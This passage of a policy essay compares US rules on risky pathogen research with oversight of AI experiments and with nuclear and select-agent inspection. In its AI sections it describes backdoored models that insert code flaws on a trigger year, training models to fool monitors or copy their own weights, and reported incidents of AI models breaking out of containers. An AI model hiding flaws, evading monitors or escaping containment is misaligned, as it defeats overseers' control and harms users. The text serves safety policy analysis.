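NIH had funded both projects without any special review of this danger. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It reversed its advice the following March, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case, and both papers appeared in full. The viruses already existed when the board first reviewed the papers, so it could only try to control information about them.

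Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous agents a month after the pause ended.

### A list, a pause and a committee

The government's first general policy, from March 2012, covered "dual-use" research, whose results could help or harm people. A project needed review if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs. At first the funding agencies did the checking. In September 2014 a companion policy required scientists to notify their institutions of such work. The institutions had to evaluate it and report to the government or risk losing federal money. Medical Xpress (2014) reported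 that officials had recently checked a few hundred projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and found that only a handful met the criteria.

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom. That October the government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue. During the pause a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, analysed the risks and benefits of such research, and NSABB (2016) used the analysis in its recommendations.

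The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS, the US health department, set up a review committee. The new framework covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". Roughly, this meant a pathogen that could spread widely and cause serious disease in people, and that somebody had made more transmissible or virulent. The committee applied eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks and that there was no safer way to answer the scientific question.

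By 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. It saw only what the funding agency chose to send it, and the framework excluded vaccine development and the monitoring of natural strains, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean that very few dangerous experiments existed. The government's own advisers also complained about how the framework worked, according to the U.S. Right to Know headline *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*.

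One NIH grant shows how such screening could fail. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, shared the grant with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which planned to make hybrid coronaviruses. In 2016, an NIH committee had to decide whether the pause applied to this work. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that members privately discussed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let the project through. However, NIH required the scientists to stop and report the result if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

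In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report viral growth above a tenfold limit. EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in a 2018 progress report, and that the figures counted copies of viral genes rather than live virus. HHS later barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it. Few outcome tests are as precise as a tenfold limit on growth, but the two sides still disagreed about what to measure, and NIH had relied on EcoHealth to report the result.

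### The policy that lasted a year

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the earlier ones. It covered many more pathogens than the original 15, and sent the most dangerous projects to a federal department for review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic". Others complained that the public would still learn little about the projects the government evaluated.

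Institutions had until 6 May 2025 to comply with the 2024 policy. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would stop accepting applications for such research and withdraw its instructions for the policy.

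Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. Other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop valuable, low-risk research. That July, NIH suspended 40 projects. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, found that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list of suspended projects because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

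The replacement policy took more than 14 months instead of 120 days.

### The July 2026 test: an outcome and a harm

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It applies to anything biological that can cause disease or other harm, whether or not it appears on a list. Its test has two parts. The first concerns seven outcomes:

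- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life
- weakening the body's immune response or a vaccine's effect
- helping the agent resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
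- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product.

The condition about harm to society is needed to exclude the many harmless experiments that produce a listed outcome. For instance, vaccine makers adapt flu strains to grow well in hens' eggs. Taken literally, that could count as changing the hosts a virus can infect, but it is unlikely to harm society. The condition is hard to apply because scientists can often say in advance whether they are trying to change a virus's hosts, but have much less basis for predicting the resulting harm to society.

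An experiment meets the first part if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. "Seeks" would cover Fouchier's ferret experiments, and applies even if an experiment fails. "Achieves" covers a dangerous result that nobody expected. "Substantial risk" covers a scientist who has a different aim but should have foreseen the danger.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both parts. A wider category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, includes projects that could have such results, unless experts would consider those results highly unlikely. Agencies can fund those projects only after a review.

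### From attestation to penalty

The lead scientist must decide before applying for funding whether the project falls into either category, and must attest to the answer in writing. An official at the scientist's institution certifies the application. If the answer is "potentially", the scientist and an institutional review entity carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis. The entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

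If the funding agency is still interested, the scientist and the entity write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must explain how they will change the experiment to keep it from becoming the prohibited kind. The 2017 committee could approve the creation of a more dangerous virus if the benefits were large enough. The new system officially prohibits that, although under a footnote, people applying the definition must still weigh the value of medical countermeasures against the harm. Some of the weighing of risks and benefits therefore now happens when people decide what counts as dangerous.

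A single independent body then reviews the project for the whole government. Its members must include specialists in microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and other fields, and the government must name them. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for certain emergencies and national security work. The funding agency makes the final decision.

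Scientists must keep checking a project's risk after the work starts. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. They must also stop and report a project that has moved into the "potential" category, but the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties can apply both to deliberately false attestations and to failing to recognise and report a danger that nobody had anticipated. Each grant must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue over a false attestation under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that allows damages of up to three times the government's loss.

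### Private money, computers and missed deadlines

The prohibition applies only to federally funded research. A university that receives federal money must also check its privately funded projects and report dangerous ones once a year, but the policy does not stop it from carrying them out. A company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, although ignoring them could affect its chances of getting grants and contracts later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all such research.

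The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country or organisation on a government list of concern. Otherwise, a scientist may use AI to design a new virus, and the rules apply only once somebody proposes to make it. The White House plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in biology and AI, but the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) goes further, recommending that reviewers assess a model's abilities, its intended use and any safer alternatives before AI-assisted biological research begins, and check again as the work continues.

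In biology, the exemption still leaves a point for review, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. An AI experiment may have no such point, because all of it takes place on computers and the dangerous product is a file.

Much of the new system may not be running yet. The agencies had 90 days to set up the review body, or until 26 October according to Huxiu. One section of the policy gave them 120 days to publish guidance for institutions, and another gave them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day figure and keeps suspended projects on hold until NIH has its own requirements. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, also says the suspension will last until both the guidance and the review body are in place. By early December the 90-day and 120-day deadlines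 had passed, but NIH does not appear to have published its guidance or lifted the suspension. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review entities.

### Supporters and critics of the new policy

The government defends the policy on grounds of clarity and independence. The summary page of the same name (2026) by ASPR, the HHS office that deals with health emergencies, describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work. The three reviews under the 2017 framework support him on this point. An agency that wants a project to succeed should not be the only one to decide whether outsiders review it.

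The claim of clarity is weaker. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries particular weight because he wants strict controls. Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, believes the new one is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She also told *Science* that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, since they do it to find out.

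The American Society for Microbiology argues that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Safer facilities would reduce the chance of an escape, but they would not help if somebody used the published results to make a weapon, or reduce the harm if a much more transmissible virus got out.

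The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that the critics' fear of overreach is reasonable. A broad definition does the most damage when the penalties are severe, because a scientist who might lose five years of funding will avoid any experiment that might fall under it. Lists of organisms had their own faults, but scientists could check their experiments against them. The government could partly fix this problem by publishing worked examples of permitted and prohibited experiments, and the review body's annual public reports could eventually serve the same purpose.

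### What random audits can catch

Most projects will never reach the review body, because their scientists will attest that they are safe. The policy lets the body randomly audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. Suppose it audits the full 25%, every audit of a false attestation exposes it, and a laboratory submits three false ones. The chance that none of the three is audited is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so the chance of exposing at least one is about 58%.

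| Share audited | Chance that an audit detects a false attestation | Exposure of one false attestation | Exposure of at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 58% |
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

A 25% chance of losing five years of funding would deter most people, but the body may audit at most 25% of negative attestations, and the policy does not require it to audit any. If agencies received 20,000 negative attestations a year, auditing a quarter would mean 5,000 audits, or about 20 every working day. A single board that also has to finish its main reviews within 90 days would probably manage far fewer. Auditors could do better by concentrating on work with dangerous pathogens and auditing little else.

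Audits of paperwork also work better against lies than against honest mistakes. If a scientist failed to foresee a danger, an auditor who reads the same proposal may miss it too.

### AI experiments that resemble gain-of-function research

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "gain-of-function research" for experiments in which researchers intentionally train an AI system to be harmful to understand the risks. It says such work can be useful, but that an experiment on an advanced system might uncover abilities much worse than expected. It concludes that this research may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of information.

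AI companies already do this kind of work. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious user could achieve with the weights. It reported that this version was still weaker in those areas than its existing o3 model. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models they had trained to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

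Safety researchers call models like these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes the idea, which it credits to Hubinger and colleagues. Researchers induce one part of a feared behaviour under artificial conditions, then move gradually towards more realistic ones with less deliberate prompting. The evidence becomes more worrying as it moves from a model that is capable of the behaviour, to one that shows it when researchers induce it, to one that develops it in normal training, and then to one that develops it even in training designed to discourage it.

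Some AI safety researchers reject the comparison with virology. They argue mainly that a new pandemic virus would probably never exist if scientists did not make it, whereas AI companies are building more powerful models anyway. If dangerous behaviour is coming, it is better to study it in a weak model before it appears in a strong one. Also, unlike a virus, a small model that inserts flaws into code does not spread by itself.

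This argument is convincing for gpt-oss. Once OpenAI released the weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power could have done the same training, so the experiment revealed a danger that the release would create in any case. The argument is much less convincing for a company's strongest internal model, because nobody else has that model, and training it to be better at hacking would create a new danger that outsiders could not create themselves. So the comparison with gain-of-function research is stronger for experiments on frontier models than for those on old or small ones.

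### An outcome test for training runs

Several of the biological outcomes have plausible AI counterparts.

| Outcome in the July 2026 policy | AI counterpart | An experiment it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes more harmful | Greater ability to hack or to help make weapons | Training a model on hacking to find its upper limit |
| It resists treatment | Harmful behaviour that survives safety training | Building in a hidden behaviour and trying to remove it |
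| It avoids detection | Concealment of actions from monitors | Training a model to fool a monitor, so as to improve the monitor |
| It spreads more easily | Ability to copy itself to other computers | Training an agent to move its own weights |
| Somebody revives an extinct agent | Recovery of an ability that the developer had removed | Retraining a model on dangerous biology that the developer had filtered out |

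The outcome in the first row would cause the most trouble. Most virologists do not try to make viruses more harmful, so a rule about greater harm applies to only a small share of their work. AI developers try to make almost every new model better at programming, which usually makes it better at hacking too. Without some minimum level of danger, the test would cover nearly every large training run.

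The second half of the biological test, significant harm to society, would need a more precise equivalent for AI. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno defines a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. A model that let an untrained criminal break into a water company's controls would meet this standard, but one that only scored higher on a hacking quiz would not. A regulator would have to list the actors and harms in advance, and update the list as defences improved.

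"Seeks" would cover all the experiments in the table but not a model that acquires the same ability by accident, which *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) considers a real possibility for general-purpose models. "Substantial risk" would have to cover those cases, and "achieves" would at least require the developer to stop and report once tests revealed the ability. The July 2026 policy's combination of all three terms therefore suits AI well, although its definition of harm does not.

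None of the seven outcomes corresponds to training a model to automate AI research, because a virus does not help scientists design the next virus. An AI law would have to add this outcome to the list. Companies openly seek this ability, so intent would be easy to establish. Harm would be harder to show, because it would come from later models that the first one helped to build.

The ability to automate research is also likely to grow over many training runs. Small steps add up, as they do in change control and as they did in Rotterdam, where the virus changed only a little in each ferret. For automated research, it would make more sense to review a programme of runs together and set a level of performance at which the developer must stop and return for further review.

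A 90-day review of each experiment would be unworkable at companies that change their models daily. Reviewers could approve a class of routine experiments once and individually review only the most dangerous experiments, such as those that deliberately increase the hacking ability of the company's strongest model.

An outright ban like the one in the July 2026 policy would be a mistake for AI. It would have prohibited a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss if reviewers judged the possible harm large enough, even though that test helped OpenAI decide whether releasing the weights was safe. The 2017 framework would suit AI better, because its reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment and asked whether a safer one would answer the same question. For AI, the safer experiment will often be the same one run on a weaker model, which fits the gradual approach in *Scheming AIs*.

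### Who would declare an AI experiment

As in biology, the researcher who plans an AI experiment knows the most about its purpose and would be the natural person to make the first declaration. A review group inside the company could then check it, but its members would find it difficult to avoid conflicts of interest, because employees of AI companies often own shares in them. An outside body would have to decide on the most dangerous experiments, and the company should not be the only one to choose which experiments that body sees.

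Biology also has a partial safeguard that AI lacks, because biologists build careers on publishing and other people eventually see much of what they did. The world learned about the altered H5N1 viruses because the scientists who made them wanted credit. An AI company may publish nothing about an experiment on its newest model, so a false declaration about it could go undiscovered unless an employee revealed it.

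On the other hand, an auditor can check an AI declaration more directly. If a developer attests that a training run will not produce a dangerous level of hacking ability, the auditor can test the finished model for it. With so few frontier developers, a regulator could do this for every large run instead of a quarter of them. It could also learn which companies predict their results well, and require outside review more often for those that do not.

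Penalties for honest errors need more care than the July 2026 policy gives them. A company that risked a five-year sanction for failing to foresee a model's ability would have a reason to avoid discovering that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised the same problem about capability tests. An AI law could instead punish developers for skipping a required test or hiding the result, but not for a wrong forecast if they reported the error at once.

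The biggest obstacle is that the government can't enforce review of AI experiments by withholding grants. Losing federal grants for five years would close many university laboratories, but the leading AI developers don't depend on them. Requiring review of their experiments would therefore take a statute, as would requiring containment levels. Constitutional limits on controlling research might restrict what that statute could prohibit. The closest equivalent to cutting off funding would be suspending a company's permission to start large training runs, which is possible only if the law requires such permission.

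## Inspectors, incident reports and penalties

A licence protects people only if the company follows its terms. The US government therefore stations inspectors at every nuclear plant and can enter, without warning, a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens. In autumn 2026 Anthropic began a voluntary version of this by giving outside evaluators workspace in its offices and access to its internal tools.

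### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC has stationed inspectors at plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They are government employees and may not own shares in the companies they oversee. They attend the plant's morning meetings, watch tests of safety equipment and read workers' reports of faults. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to check matters such as fire protection.

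A federal rule gives these inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the same security and radiation checks. The owner must provide them with a free office. The owner also may not warn staff that an inspector is coming, so an inspector who arrives at night can see how the night shift normally works.

The NRC normally moves its inspectors after at most seven years at a site, because people who share a workplace for years tend to become friends, and friendship is one way a company can capture its regulator. A new inspector needs time to learn the plant, but a reactor changes so slowly that the knowledge stays useful for the whole posting.

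### Reporting deadlines and graded enforcement

Two inspectors can't watch a whole plant, so the owner must also report problems. Under long-standing NRC rules, the owner has one hour to report a declared emergency, four hours to report an unplanned automatic shutdown, and eight hours to report serious damage to a safety barrier. For many events, it must also explain the cause in a written report within 60 days, so that other plants can look for the same fault.

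These deadlines are far shorter than the 15 days that California gives AI developers to report most critical safety incidents. But a short deadline helps only if the company notices the incident. A reactor that shuts itself down is hard to miss, whereas Anthropic didn't discover a January break-in by one of its models until August. A reporting rule for AI would need to require companies to search their records.

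Since 2000 the NRC has graded most safety problems by how much they raise the estimated yearly chance of core damage. A problem is green if the increase is below 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red above that. Worse colours bring more inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. AI developers have no comparable risk estimates, so an AI regulator would need a cruder scale, such as one based on how many safeguards failed and how many remained.

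The NRC can fine an owner more than $350,000 per violation per day, but a shutdown usually costs more. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales each day it is idle. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a large developer could easily afford, and gives the state no power to suspend training or internal use.

### What the inspectors missed

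In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant had resident inspectors, but the NRC learned of the sleeping from a tip. Twenty years later, somebody told the NRC that security guards there were sleeping on duty. The agency passed the complaint to the plant's owner, which said it had found no evidence. A guard then filmed sleeping colleagues, and a television station broadcast the video.

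The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came closer to an accident. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. NRC staff had seen acid deposits but had not recognised their significance, and the owner had given the agency inaccurate information. The NRC had considered making the plant shut down earlier to look for cracks, but let it run for several more weeks. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced that decision.

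Inspectors had access similar to that of employees at both plants. At Davis-Besse, they also needed the expertise to interpret the deposits and a regulator willing to act on what they found. The Peach Bottom cases show the value of letting employees complain safely to somebody outside the company, and the danger of sending their complaints back to the company to investigate.

### The industry's own inspectors and shared liability

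After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant every few years and grade it. INPO shares the grades confidentially with the companies' chief executives, so a poor grade embarrasses a plant's owner in front of the other companies. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's judgements.

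Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that this peer pressure worked partly because the NRC backed it up. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years without much effect. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO sent a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Without a regulator to back it up, an AI industry body would probably have as little effect as INPO had at Peach Bottom before the shutdown.

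Owners also have a financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, each site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If damages from an accident exceed that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, that adds roughly $15 billion. The plant operator's insurance pays even if a supplier was at fault. In a serious accident the operator also gives up several legal defences, so victims need not prove negligence.

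A pool of the same size for AI would require $1.5 billion each from ten developers, or $3 billion each from five. Developers would then have a strong reason to object to their rivals' poor security. But the pool would cover only part of the cost of a catastrophe. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that Fukushima would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, then roughly $190 billion. If damages exceeded the American limit, Congress would decide whether and how to compensate the victims.

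### The Federal Select Agent Program

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program that registers laboratories holding select agents. Inspectors check a laboratory before it gets its certificate, which lasts at most three years. They may return without notice and copy its records. The laboratory must also inspect itself every year. If it loses an agent, or an agent escapes containment, it must notify the program immediately and file a written report within seven days.

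The FBI checks everyone who needs access to the agents against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep watching for warning signs. The government added that requirement after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax and had serious psychiatric problems. He kept his access to a high-security laboratory for years after the attacks.

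The number of registered organisations fell from about 290 in 2015 to roughly 230 in 2023. Annual reports from those years typically listed around 200 releases, which include any exposure of a worker as well as any escape of an agent from its containment equipment. A CDC study by Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) found 639 reported releases and 88 reported losses between 2004 and 2010. Eleven people were infected, and none died. Reports rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, probably because laboratories had become better at reporting.

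Suspensions are rare but can affect prominent laboratories. In 2019 CDC halted select agent work at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of problems with how the laboratory decontaminated waste water. It did not return to full operation until the following year.

Outsiders uncovered some serious lapses. Texas A&M University failed to report a worker's *Brucella* infection in 2006, and an activist group found out through a public records request. The university later paid a $1 million penalty. In 2015 a private company discovered that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent it live anthrax. For about a decade, Dugway had been shipping live samples to laboratories around the world, wrongly believing they were dead. Dead samples fell outside the program's rules, and Dugway itself decided which samples were dead. An AI law that exempted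 models their developers judged harmless would have the same weakness.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that the program was not fully independent, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that the program regulates. The two agencies had already agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. The office also found that the program did not aim its inspections at the riskiest work.

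### Whether inspections prevent accidents

American reactors have become more reliable. The typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but by the 2000s most went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Resident inspectors, INPO, better training and new equipment all arrived in that period, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to any one of them. Owners also have a financial incentive to avoid shutdowns, because they earn nothing while a reactor is shut. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, when plants moved from regulated prices to selling power on open markets. An AI developer has less of this incentive, because a model can break out during a test without interrupting sales.

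The best causal evidence on inspections comes from ordinary workplaces. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied California firms that the state's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. This shows that inspections can prevent common accidents. Nobody can run the same study on reactor meltdowns or laboratory-made pandemics, because they are too rare.

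### Anthropic's commitment and the White House accord

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He cited the bank supervisors who work inside some of the banks they oversee.

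METR argued in 2025 that tests shortly before release come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and that testing the finished model cannot reveal these. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose well before the final version that outsiders usually test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

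Anthropic has since named several evaluators. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The six members of METR's team use Anthropic's equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

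OpenAI has promised outside auditing too. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page document calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
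- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers training, which most AI laws regulate only indirectly. But it is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding while saying that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, much as the US nuclear industry does through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but they have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to enforce rules.

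OpenAI had separately proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents to the public, after it identified six new incidents. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that outside auditors would help with complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that such measures were good but depended on the companies' goodwill.

### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors compared

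| | NRC resident inspectors | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The NRC | Anthropic chooses the organisation |
| Who pays? | The NRC, mostly from compulsory fees on the companies it regulates | METR, which takes no money from AI developers but accepts free use of their models |
| What may they see? | By law, whatever regular employees can see | By agreement, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see |
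| Whom must they tell? | The NRC, which publishes most inspection reports | METR may tell the public, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Can they stop work? | Not by themselves, but the NRC can order a shutdown | No, though they can publish criticism |

The two groups differ least in access and most in authority. A plant owner can't dismiss a troublesome inspector, but Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. Gyges (2026) makes the same point in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* but objects most strongly to METR's lack of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. It also accepts free model use worth a lot of money. Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is too small for the job.

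Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. People who understand frontier models often know one another, so a strict ban on social ties might exclude many of the best evaluators. Financial conflicts are easier to prevent. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. However, Accenture has a large business helping clients use Claude, so it is hard to see how it is financially independent of Anthropic.

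A law could keep private evaluators and still fix much of this. A regulator could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, rotate them between companies and require them to report serious problems directly to the regulator. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### METR's published disagreements with Anthropic

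METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's work, which is some evidence against the claim that it is too close to the company to do so. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff.

In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version said that the company might plausibly exceed that factor. An outsider who read only the public report could not have found this difference, but METR saw both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)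 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but said that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, data from training, and interviews with researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, although 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

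METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage fits an agreed category of sensitive information. Nuclear companies can also ask to keep trade secrets out of public documents, but the NRC sees the secrets and decides whether the request is justified. An AI law could similarly give a regulator the full report and let it settle disputes about redactions.

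### Risk reports, audit levels and records

Delaney and colleagues propose a common format for reports on internal use. It covers the means, motive and opportunity behind two main dangers, models that misbehave on their own and insiders who misuse them. Such reports would be more useful if they had to include counts of actual incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not told the congressman how many times in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers, and had not released the logs he asked for.

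Reports also need a label showing how thoroughly they were checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels. The lowest is an audit limited in time and scope, and the highest is continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's study of Anthropic's research would probably fall well short of the highest level, because METR worked from records and interviews and Anthropic could decline its requests. A regulator could accept a low level for a modest model but require a higher one before a developer used a much stronger model to build its successor.

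Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that auditing may be premature. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but AI developers don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control that anyone could confirm or refute. This is a good reason to start with facts that an auditor can check now, such as who can access the weights and whether every agent's actions are logged.

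Nuclear liability gives another reason to keep such logs. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on Three Mile Island. A federal judge rejected their claims in 1996, mainly because they could not show they had received a high enough dose. Some instruments had gone off scale during the accident, so the two sides disputed how much radiation had escaped. Nuclear plants must measure their releases and keep records of workers' doses, and those records can later help settle who was harmed.

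Victims of an AI accident would find it even harder to trace the cause, since they may not be able to tell which model carried out an attack over the internet. A liability law could require developers to keep detailed logs of their agents' actions for several years. If a company destroyed its logs or refused to produce them, the court could presume that its model had caused the harm. The EU's Product Liability Directive already uses a similar presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence about a defective product.

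### Staff, secrets and constant change

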